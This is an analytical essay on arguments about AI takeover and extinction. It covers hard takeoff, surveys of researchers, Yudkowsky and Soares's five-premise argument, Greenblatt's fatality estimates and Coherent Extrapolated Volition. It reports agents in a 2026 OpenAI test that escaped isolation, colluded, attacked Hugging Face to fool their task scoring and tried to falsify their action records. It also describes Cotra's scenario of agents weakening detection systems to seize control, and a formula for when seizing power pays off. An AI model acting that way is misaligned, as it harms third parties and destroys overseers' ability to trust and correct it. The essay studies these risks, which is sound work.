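| Premise | Middle outcome it excludes | What would bring that outcome back |
|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff | People notice that an AI is partly faulty and correct it, or argue in public about what it should do. | A rise to superintelligence that takes years |
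| One dominant system | Several AIs with different goals and owners hold each other in check or divide the world between them. | Rivals close behind the leader |
| Narrow target | An AI with roughly decent goals produces a flawed but bearable world. | Goals that still work tolerably well when they are slightly wrong |

The case for a hard takeoff sets two pressures against each other. A better AI is better at improving AI, but the easiest improvements probably come first. If $I$ is the machine's ability, a simple way to combine them is

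$$\frac{dI}{dt} = cI^{a},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $a$ measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. When $a$ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and growth runs away. When $a$ equals 1, the doublings come at regular intervals, and when it is less than 1 they get slower. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that the rate was hard to estimate but thought it would be high. They expected that by the time anyone wrote the right software there would be plenty of cheap hardware on which to run many fast copies. They also described humans as possibly the "dumbest species" able to produce a technological civilisation, so there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level. These are good reasons to take a hard takeoff seriously, but they don't tell us the value of $a$.

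A hard takeoff makes a single dominant system more likely, but the leader's head start must also be longer than the takeoff. A project six weeks ahead of its rivals will be the only dominant one if the takeoff lasts three days, but one of many if it lasts five years. Yudkowsky and colleagues also compared human beings, as the first intelligent species, to the first self-copying molecule, which was crude but mattered because it came first. They thought the first self-improving AIs might have a similarly large effect on what followed. The comparison supports the idea of a lasting influence better than that of a single ruler, since the molecule's descendants include millions of species that compete with one another.

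They argued that the target is narrow because human values are extremely complicated and people cannot see the complexity by looking into their own minds. A designer who writes down a list of good-sounding rules will therefore leave things out, and a very powerful machine will act on the list as written. They wanted the AI to learn values by observing people, asking them questions or even scanning their brains.

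Yet their own example of an AI with the values of 1800 is a middle outcome. People would survive in its world, some as masters and others as slaves. The AI would not meet the definition of Friendly AI, but it would not kill everyone either. Anyone who fears that only a few will benefit should worry about this kind of future. The division into two outcomes is closest to true if "unfriendly" covers every future in which the AI's goals are wrong, and much less convincing if it covers only extinction.

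The 2001 design suggests why Yudkowsky might have expected no outcome between the two extremes. An AI good enough to want its mistakes corrected would keep improving, while one that fell just short would defend its mistakes forever. Two machines that looked almost the same at first could therefore lead to very different outcomes. This reasoning holds only if the ability to correct oneself is more or less all or nothing. A machine might correct its errors of fact but keep its errors of value, and the outcome would then fall between the two extremes.

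The word "Singularity" has probably helped to hide such possibilities. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that writers use it both for one of the greatest threats to human existence and for humanity's most magnificent transcendence. In his account, the threat usually comes from AI and the transcendence from people who merge with technology. That division is too neat, since Yudkowsky expected either result from AI and Vinge's reviewer had feared an elite of enhanced humans. But Eden is right that the word encourages people to think in extremes. He also reports the view of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts that superintelligence is coming but does not see it as a sharp break, because on a cosmic scale it matters no more than earlier leaps in complexity. An event that is unremarkable on that scale could still kill everyone alive.

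### The outcomes in between

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already drawn up a longer list of disasters in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which Yudkowsky and colleagues recommended to their readers. He counted a risk as existential if it would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In what he called a "bang", everyone dies in a sudden disaster, such as one caused by a badly programmed superintelligence. In a "crunch", humanity survives but can never develop further. In a "shriek", some people or machines go beyond the human condition but realise only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a civilisation more advanced than ours slowly loses everything we value.

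Bostrom classed rule by a few as a "shriek." A small group that controlled the first superintelligence could choose its goals and shape the world to suit the group's own peculiar values. This future is hard to place in a strict two-way division, because the group may have built exactly the machine it wanted and may be very happy with it.

A crunch is also easier to bring about than a bang. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the collapse of civilisation from human extinction. People live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so an AI that destroyed the world's institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors. Extinction could also happen without a collapse first. Showing that AI will ruin civilisation is therefore not enough to show that everybody will die.

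Jan Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people could lose control without a hard takeoff, through "gradual disempowerment". In Jedlička's summary, machines first become better than human experts in many connected fields. Employers replace their workers and then the people who make economic decisions. AI-generated material changes the culture and may exploit human weaknesses. Finally, states run efficiently through AI without needing citizens to take part. Institutions have then stopped serving human interests, and nobody can easily change them back. This can happen without any machine seizing power, and everyone may still be alive at the end.

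The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, also writing in 2025, distinguishes "decisive" risks, which arrive as one abrupt catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones, which build up from smaller harms. In her "Perfect Storm" scenario, society faces manipulation by AI assistants, attacks on computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption, declining trust and the loss of rights. It might survive any one of these, but their combined effect leaves it with so little resilience that a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

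These scenarios change how an outcome comes about more than how many outcomes are possible. Kasirzadeh's scenario still ends in a catastrophe that humanity can't undo. Kulveit and colleagues leave more room for a middle outcome, because a person with no say over the future may still live comfortably for a long time. They also show why making each AI do what its owner wants may not be enough, since the damage in their scenario comes from what all the owners do together.

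Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds both accounts implausible. He objects that almost all the feedback in them makes matters worse. In these accounts, society slides towards disaster and nobody organises against it, although people have often fought over new technology and changed its course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as an open door, which people still have to decide whether to walk through. He also stresses that people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could similarly cause what he calls a "social singularity", a sudden break in society before any superintelligence exists.

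Jedlička's criticism is strong against a slow decline that everyone can watch, but much weaker against a hard takeoff, which leaves people no time to organise. Resistance may also fail. In his own example, the atomic bomb, the weapon's success showed governments what scientists could do for them and helped to create a permanent military industry. Public alarm about AI might produce a treaty, but it might also convince each government that it must develop AI before its rivals do. He does show that a forecast can change the future it describes. The Singularitarians are a small example, since their expectations led them to found an institute.

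### How researchers spread their bets

If AI researchers accepted the two-outcome argument, they would put nearly all their probability on extremely good and extremely bad futures. They did not do so in 2016, when the research project AI Impacts ran its first large survey. Respondents had to divide 100 per cent between five long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives these median answers:

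| Long-run effect on humanity | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad (for example, human extinction) | 5% |

The figures add up to 80 because each is the median for its own category. The three middle outcomes account for 55 of those 80 points, or more than two-thirds. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an earlier poll in which experts gave about a one-in-three chance to a "bad" or "extremely bad" result, but that figure combines ordinary disappointment with human extinction.

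Hope and fear tend to occur in the same people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which 68 per cent thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. According to AI Impacts, nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

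*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes one question, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 respondents, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

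These answers show that many researchers take the worst outcomes seriously but assign most of the probability to other outcomes. We can't learn from the answers whether disaster would be sudden or gradual, because someone who expects an unfriendly AI to kill everyone in a week and someone who expects Kulveit's slow loss of influence could both answer 20 per cent. The answers are also guesses about something that has never happened, from experts in building AI rather than in forecasting its effects.

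Asked about the next thirty years, more researchers were worried about the kinds of harm on Kasirzadeh's list than about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 per cent thought so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46 per cent for such an AI.

A more recent but far smaller poll also has many answers between the extremes. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be very or fairly good, 19.4 per cent expected it to be somewhat negative and 9.7 per cent extremely negative.

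## The argument that unfriendly AI would kill everyone

Yudkowsky (2006) drafted the best-known early version of this argument as a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. He wrote it mainly for people who might try to build a Friendly AI and get it wrong. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case again for the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they ask the world to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

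Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is narrower than the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, the claim is about a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", so one built differently might turn out better. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, points out in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence won't kill anyone if progress stops before it arrives. If it does arrive, Yudkowsky and Soares think that people will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

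The argument has five premises:

1. Intelligence does not fix goals. A very capable mind could want almost anything.
2. Most goals reward an AI for acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.
3. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend.
4. A superintelligence could overpower humanity.
5. People would then die, as a side effect of what the AI was doing or because they were in its way.

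Yudkowsky once gave the economist Bryan Caplan a similar list and asked him which statements he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first item too full of jargon to judge.

### Why a clever machine could want anything

Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. In his chapter, Yudkowsky asked why a giant insect would find her attractive. He thought the artist had treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on who is looking at her. People make the same mistake about AI if they assume that any sufficiently intelligent machine will see that human life is precious.

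Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a huge map, with humanity in one tiny circle. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Bostrom made a similar point about the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem about as different as any two people's can be, but someone comparing their brains might not be able to tell which was whose.

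This is a good argument that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. It is a much weaker guide to how likely an unkind AI is, because developers choose designs they think will be useful to people rather than picking them at random. They also now train AIs on an enormous amount of human writing.

Ben Goertzel called the institute's argument the "Scary Idea". *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) summarises it as the claim that an advanced AI built without a provably Friendly design will probably have a hard takeoff, and will probably have a mind that, like the great majority of possible minds, wouldn't keep humans around. Goertzel thought the argument made sense given its premises, but he didn't accept them. He doubted, among other things, that people trying to build a helpful AI would end up with anything like a random choice from all possible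 minds.

### Why it might want resources

The second premise explains why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could still be dangerous. Suppose an AI's goal is to make paperclips. It will make more of them if it has more steel and electricity, and none if somebody switches it off. The same is true if its goal is to prove theorems or cure diseases. An AI that can work out what helps it reach its goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, even without greed or a fear of death.

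How strong this pressure is depends on the goal. Suppose that an AI has a probability $p$ of achieving its goal by ordinary means. It could instead try to seize power, which would guarantee success but has a probability $f$ of failing and leaving it switched off. If it cares only about its goal, seizing power is the better choice when

$$1 - f > p.$$

An AI whose only goal is to book a flight might succeed 99 per cent of the time without a takeover, so it should attempt one only if the risk of failure is below 1 per cent. An AI whose goal is to turn as much of the galaxy as possible into paperclips has almost no chance of doing so with human permission, so even a risky takeover looks worthwhile.

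So the premise is much stronger for ambitious, open-ended goals than for small tasks with a clear end. This is perhaps only a little comforting, because companies want AIs that can pursue long, difficult projects without giving up.

### From writing goals to training them

The 2008 chapter divides the ways of giving an AI the wrong goal into philosophical and technical failures. In a philosophical failure, the programmers choose a bad goal. Yudkowsky's example is an AI programmed to bring about communism itself rather than the better life the first communists expected it to give workers. Like the machine whose final goal was "cars on the right", this AI would keep pursuing communism even if the policy wasn't working.

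In a technical failure, the machine learns something other than what its makers meant to teach it. Yudkowsky told a story, which he warned might be untrue, about an attempt to train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers trained it on 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, and it then classified another 100 correctly. But in the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

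Yudkowsky thought Bill Hibbard's plan for safe AI could fail in the same way. Hibbard had proposed machines that learned to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language and then tried to produce more of it. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built like this might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that the tank story did not apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general. A note in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a 2012 version of the chapter, adds that Hibbard had already replaced the proposal with one in which people's agreement would help teach the machine what happiness was.

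The smiley-face example is dated in one respect, since a present-day language model can explain that a smiley face is not a happy person. But Yudkowsky had anticipated the objection that the AI would know what its makers meant. He answered that an AI doesn't read its own code like a set of instructions and send it back if there has been a mistake. It can understand its makers' intentions and still do something else, unless they have given it a reason to care about those intentions.

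By the time of the 2025 book, technical failure had become the bigger worry. The 2006 draft describes how researchers could cause a catastrophe by piling up algorithms that work until they have an intelligent program they don't deeply understand, then assuming it will be friendly. Much of this now describes how companies normally make AI. A modern AI consists of billions of numbers, which a training program adjusts repeatedly to make the AI's answers score better. The developers choose the training material and the scoring, but they never write down the AI's goals, and they can't reliably read those goals from the numbers afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as growing an AI rather than crafting one.

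They compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, and a taste for sugar helped because sweet food contained energy. People ended up wanting sweetness itself, and they now make sweeteners with no calories. An AI might likewise come to want something that went along with high scores in training but has very different results once the AI has more power.

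This change makes the 2001 plan much harder to carry out. *Creating Friendly AI* assumed that programmers could build in respect for their intentions, and nobody knows how to write that directly into billions of numbers. But an AI trained on human writing starts with human ideas about fairness, cruelty and promises, which makes it less alien than the minds on Yudkowsky's map. People disagree about whether those ideas guide what the AI does or are only things it knows about.

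The argument also depends on how exact the goals have to be. Goertzel thought the institute was claiming that an AI with roughly human values would quickly drift away from them. A LessWrong reader discussing his essay thought this missed the point. The reader worried that even roughly human values are hard to build into an AI, and that most programmers underestimate the difficulty and settle for "hacky" solutions.

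Adler stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares expect people could solve alignment with enough attempts, as engineers do with most problems. But a failed attempt with a superintelligence may leave nobody alive to try again, so their argument only requires training to be unreliable on the first try.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded a company that aims to automate work, wrote that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. They considered the book the closest thing to a standard statement of the case, and complained that a book with such a title should be full of evidence. They have a stake in the answer, but their complaint is fair, because a comparison with evolution can show how training might go wrong but not how often it does.

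Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, attacked the same premise with a different argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They expect testing and a gradual increase in responsibility to catch such faults, as these have with other technologies. This is a strong answer to the old stories about machines that take orders too literally, but it works less well if an AI can tell when people are testing it and behave differently.

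### The agents that exceeded their authority

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is better evidence on this point than any parable. The company was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could find ways into software. It had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate.

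They did this mainly to find out how the automatic scoring of their tasks worked, so that they could fool it. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help one another. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active in the group quickly took part. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records the investigators studied contained at least small successful tests of this.

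This supports the premise about training more than the other premises. OpenAI did not want agents that would attack another company to get a better score, but it got hundreds of them. The falsified records are also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, since testing can catch a fault only if the system can't deceive the testers. But the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse, and an agent that cheats on an impossible test may still refuse to hurt anyone.

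The evidence on resources and shutdown is mixed. The agents did seek access and information that nobody had given them. But some risked their own tasks so that the others could learn something, and several ended their own runs in the process. This doesn't look like a survival instinct, but it fits the premise as Yudkowsky would state it, because an AI should value its own survival only when surviving helps its goal.

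In a more personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra judged that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. One reader wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description. Perhaps the system was only trying very hard to complete its task, and hiding information helped it do so. That description is calmer, but it is very close to Yudkowsky's warning, since he never thought an AI had to rebel to be dangerous.

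The incident does not test whether a superintelligence could overpower humanity or whether people would die if it did. These agents were far from superintelligent. They went to great lengths to get around a check of their records that OpenAI had never put in place.

### Could an AI overpower humanity?

Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate intelligence because the word makes them think of a professor instead of the human species. He wrote that people who say intelligence is no match for a gun overlook the fact that intelligence produced guns. Lions had better teeth and claws than people, but people won by inventing weapons that lions could not have imagined. He expected a superintelligence to surprise us in the same way.

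The AI might also think very fast. Yudkowsky calculated that the laws of physics would allow a brain that ran a million times as fast as a human one. It would experience a subjective year in 31 seconds. Such a mind would find human hands too slow, so it would first try to get faster tools. He guessed that it would develop molecular nanotechnology, perhaps within a week of learning to predict how proteins fold, though he stressed that he had only imagined this. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold became very good at predicting protein structures, but no such nanotechnology followed. AlphaFold was a narrow tool, not the fast general mind of his scenario, but its success suggests that protein folding was not the main obstacle to nanotechnology.

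In Cotra's takeover scenario, agents inside an AI company set up a hidden operation and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They recruit newer and more capable models as the company hands over more and more of its work. Eventually the agents control the company and the design of later AIs. By then, governments and armies may depend on those AIs, which would let the agents seize power by force. This is more believable than a takeover within a week using nanotechnology, because it relies mostly on people handing over control themselves. It also gives people more chances to notice. Cotra admits that the agents in July were not trying very hard to be sneaky, although she thinks they easily could have.

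Hanson's main objection, in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, concerned speed. He doubted that one project could get so far ahead of everyone else. Technologies usually improve through many small advances, and competitors copy or buy most of them, so the whole economy tends to grow together. An AI that was a little better at improving itself would still depend on what the rest of the world knew.

Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump rests partly on a comparison with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. They added uranium slowly, layer by layer, and for a long time nothing much happened. Let $k$ be the number of further improvements that each improvement to an AI makes possible. If $k$ stays at 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of

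$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k} \approx 1{,}667$$

improvements, and then progress stops. If $k$ is 1.0006, the series never ends. A tiny difference in the machine could therefore make an enormous difference to the result.

The comparison shows that slow research does not rule out a fast takeoff. But unlike uranium atoms, improvements to an AI are not all alike, and $k$ could fall as the easy ones run out. Hanson in effect denied that $k$ would stay above 1 inside a single project, even if it did for the world as a whole.

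The philosopher Colin Allen made a similar complaint in his published reply to the 2012 version of the chapter. Yudkowsky asks the reader to "flash forward" to a time when the AI is superhuman, and Allen objected that nothing explains how the AI would get there. He thought the dangers would depend on the route, since an AI that grew out of self-driving cars might pose different risks from one that grew out of military robots. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer part of this today, because companies have settled on large trained networks, but they still have to explain how a very capable AI would become an overwhelmingly powerful one.

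If Hanson is right, no single AI would rule the world, but people would not necessarily be safe. Many AIs could still overpower humanity if they cooperated. In July 2026, hundreds of agents worked together with little encouragement, which is a bad sign for the hope that AIs would keep one another in check. But these agents ran on a few related models and had similar tasks. AIs with different owners and goals might be more inclined to compete.

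Narayanan and Kapoor separate intelligence from power. They argue that people became powerful through their tools and institutions, not through improvements in individual brains, so people with good AI tools will become more powerful too. New technology also takes a long time to spread through hospitals, courts and factories, however clever it is, which leaves time to add safeguards. Their account describes most technologies well, but they assume that the people using the tools will stay in charge of them. Cotra fears that people will give up that control.

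### Would everyone die?

In the chapter, Yudkowsky explained that an unfriendly AI would not hate people, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". It might also kill people because they could switch it off or build a rival. He therefore quickly concluded that an AI that took over would kill everyone. Some people who take the danger of a takeover very seriously think he reached that conclusion too quickly.

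Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, is one of them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, on average about half of living people would die, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. He counts a takeover as causing extinction only if it leads to every human's death within 300 years, and he counts someone as dead if an AI changes them into a very different person without their consent.

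| Cause of death | How it would happen | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | The AIs' industry makes the Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. | 15% |
| The struggle for power | Killing people makes it easier to win control or keep it. | 5% |
| Wanting people dead or altered | Training has left the AIs with strange preferences about humans. | 4% |

These add up to roughly his 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the overall share is

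$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51.$$

Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky that everyone would die if the AIs had complete power and no reason to keep people alive. But he thinks a very small reason might be enough, because sparing people would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He puts the chance that they would have such a reason at about 85 per cent. They might care slightly about people, or expect a reward from someone who does, such as aliens they meet later. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small reason would not be enough, perhaps because the AIs were in a hurry or were competing with one another. This leaves about a 70 per cent chance that the AIs would have a small reason to spare people and that it would be enough.

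One reader shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put the chance that AIs would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If AIs have taken over, alignment has failed, and it would be surprising if a genuine concern for living people had survived that failure. The reader thought a distorted form of concern was more likely, such as an AI creating simulated humans to praise its work all day.

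The amount of caring required may also not be "small". If saving the Earth means giving up a billionth of everything, and the AIs could reach several billion galaxies, they may have to give up a whole galaxy with a hundred billion stars. An AI that always valued twice as many stars twice as much would have to care more about people than about all those stars. Greenblatt's argument works better if each extra galaxy is worth less to the AI than the last, as an extra pound is worth little to a rich person, or if the AI has some special attachment to the first planet it knew.

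I would not rely on any of these percentages very heavily, and Greenblatt himself calls his notes low-effort and speculative.

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly thought the chance that a takeover would kill billions was closer to 50 per cent than 99.

Survivors would have little in common with the elect of a religion. Most of Greenblatt's reasons why AIs might spare people apply to everyone alike. The closest to an exception is that AIs might want to keep some human allies during the takeover, which could make people who were useful to them safer for a while. Even then, the survivors might live in shelters or as copies inside computers, and they would have no control over the future. For this reason, Greenblatt doesn't think the chance of extinction after a takeover should much affect what people do now.

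### How confident the premises allow anyone to be

Since the argument needs all five premises, its conclusion is less certain than any of them. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 90 per cent should give the whole argument 59 per cent, and someone who gives each 60 per cent should give it 8 per cent:

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59, \qquad 0.6^5 \approx 0.08.$$

Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier premises being true. For example, the probability that a superintelligence could overpower humanity should be estimated for one that seeks resources and has goals nobody intended.

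A single doubtful premise can matter more than all the others. If the first four premises are each 90 per cent likely and the last is 25 per cent likely, as Greenblatt estimates, the chance of extinction is about 16 per cent, although the chance of a takeover is still 66 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that everyone would die, a person has to be about 99 per cent sure of every premise.

Yudkowsky has objected to careless uses of this kind of calculation. Anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability, especially if they forget how much the early steps should raise their confidence in the later ones. The calculation may also leave out other routes to the same disaster. But in his 2008 chapter he gave the opposite warning, that each added detail makes a story less probable even though it often makes the story sound more convincing.

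The title of the 2025 book expresses no such doubts. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that this was deliberate. MIRI's leaders sincerely hold the view, and they also think the public is tired of cautious language and might turn against AI if somebody put the case plainly. This may be good campaigning, but readers can reject the title's certainty and still be alarmed, because even an 8 per cent chance of killing everyone is enormous.

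### From urging speed to urging a halt

In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. By the time he wrote the chapter, he wanted the first one to be Friendly, and he thought somebody had to get it right at the first attempt, before anyone else built a worse one. He did not think stopping was realistic, because halting a dangerous technology usually required what he called an "impossible unanimous strategy", in which one person who carried on could ruin it for everyone. He compared relying on such a strategy to dealing cards from a pack and hoping never to reach the ace of clubs.

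Yudkowsky gave up hope of winning that race. On 1 April 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). It was supposedly an April Fool's joke, but he wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares asked for the strategy that Yudkowsky had once called impossible. MIRI's online supplement to their book includes a draft treaty. Changes in the technology make this reversal less surprising. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought controls would fail because the raw materials for AI were everywhere, even in wristwatches and dishwashers. Today's most capable AIs need huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. If researchers find ways to train such AIs on much less hardware, his old objection will hold again.

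His values have changed less than his policy. He used to count the people who died while they waited for the Singularity, and a halt means accepting those deaths. A halt is justified only if it lowers the risk of extinction enough to outweigh them. Whether someone believes it does depends on whether they expect superintelligence to save everyone or kill everyone.

One contributor to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, who shares Yudkowsky's fears, expects that a democratic international project would probably produce a worse result than the MIRI of 2010. It would still put a few people in a position to seize enormous power and expose the world to a danger that most people do not want. The halt also addresses this problem, because no chosen group, including Yudkowsky's own, would build the AI.

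In his forecast, unfriendly AI would kill everyone, including someone who had spent twenty-five years working on Friendly AI. A successful halt would likewise protect everyone, including people who had laughed at the warning.

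## Coherent Extrapolated Volition of 2004, on whose wishes a Friendly AI would serve

Someone who had solved the technical problems and could give a superintelligence any goal would still have to decide whose idea of a good future it should follow. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that it should follow everyone's. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and act where those wishes agreed.

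Yudkowsky didn't think choosing a Friendly AI's goals was the hardest part of building one. He compared arguing about those goals to planning the victory party before winning the revolution. But he also thought that most successful revolutions go wrong at the last step, "being nice".

### The man and the two boxes

A man called Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he thinks it is in box A, so he asks for box A. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition*, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a person's volition means asking what they would choose if they knew more or had thought for longer.

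This case is easy because a single fact separates the real Fred from the better-informed one. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks what he would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and by then he might have rejected much of what his people believe. His answer might also depend on how those years went. But some of his present wishes already bear on the question. For example, he wouldn't want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

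Yudkowsky used three terms for the ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Nobody can predict exactly what the person would want. | There is a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. |
| Muddle | The person's wishes contradict one another. | Fred won't want the banana if he gets it and will complain if he doesn't. |
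| Distance | The volition is hard to explain to the person as they are now. | At a short distance, Fred agrees as soon as he hears the explanation. At a medium distance, he needs long education and argument first. At a long distance, he can't understand it at all. |

In the first story, Fred's volition is a short distance away and not muddled. It would be muddled if he refused even to consider that the diamond might be in box B but was still indignant when he found box A empty.

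A darker example shows that the AI would judge Fred's wishes by his own standards. Fred decides to kill Steve and claims it is because Steve hurts people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition because Fred would reject it if he were more the person he wishes he were. He counts this as a medium-distance extrapolation.

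### Adding up everyone's wishes

The AI would predict what all living people would want if they were better informed. It would have to include their influence on one another, since people who grow up arguing with friends turn out differently from people who grow up alone. Then it would look for wishes that many of these better-informed people shared strongly.

This is not a majority vote. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Suppose that each person in the larger group cares with a strength of 1 and each person in the smaller group with a strength of 10. (The scale is invented.) For every hundred people, the totals are

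$$60 \times 1 = 60 \quad \text{and} \quad 10 \times 10 = 100,$$

so the smaller group prevails. A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, applies this to cruelty to animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals once they had a superintelligence to provide for them, so a small minority who strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

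The AI would need more agreement to make something happen than to stop it. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that people's remote future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can understand. That is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes were too confused to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

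Yudkowsky meant CEV only as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for working out what humanity would want to replace it with. The replacement might be a different AI, a constitution, or no AI at all. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that even his rules for weighing wishes might not belong in the starting procedure. If people needed near-unanimity to change it, they could be stuck with the programmers' first attempt.

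### Why the programmers would not choose for everyone

In the paper, Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He also says he never thought he had the authority to lay down Ten Commandments for humanity. That is hard to reconcile with *The Plan to Singularity*, where he had named himself to decide what the AI should want.

One reason to give up that power is that the programmers may be wrong about morality and not know it. In a thought experiment on Arbital, ancient Greeks build a superintelligence and tell it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Their descendants would have to live with that instruction forever. If the Greeks had instead asked the AI what people would want after learning more and hearing more arguments, they could have escaped their mistake without knowing what it was.

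Yudkowsky tested the idea on people whose values he hated. He asked what he would want al-Qaeda's programmers to do if they were building a superintelligence and were sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. They would ignore any advice to adopt his values, but they might ask what an unbeliever in their position should do to avoid ruining the future of Islam. They couldn't expect an unbeliever to follow the Qur'an, so their best advice to him would be to distrust his present beliefs and extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, Muslims included. Yudkowsky thought each side should follow the advice it would give the other.

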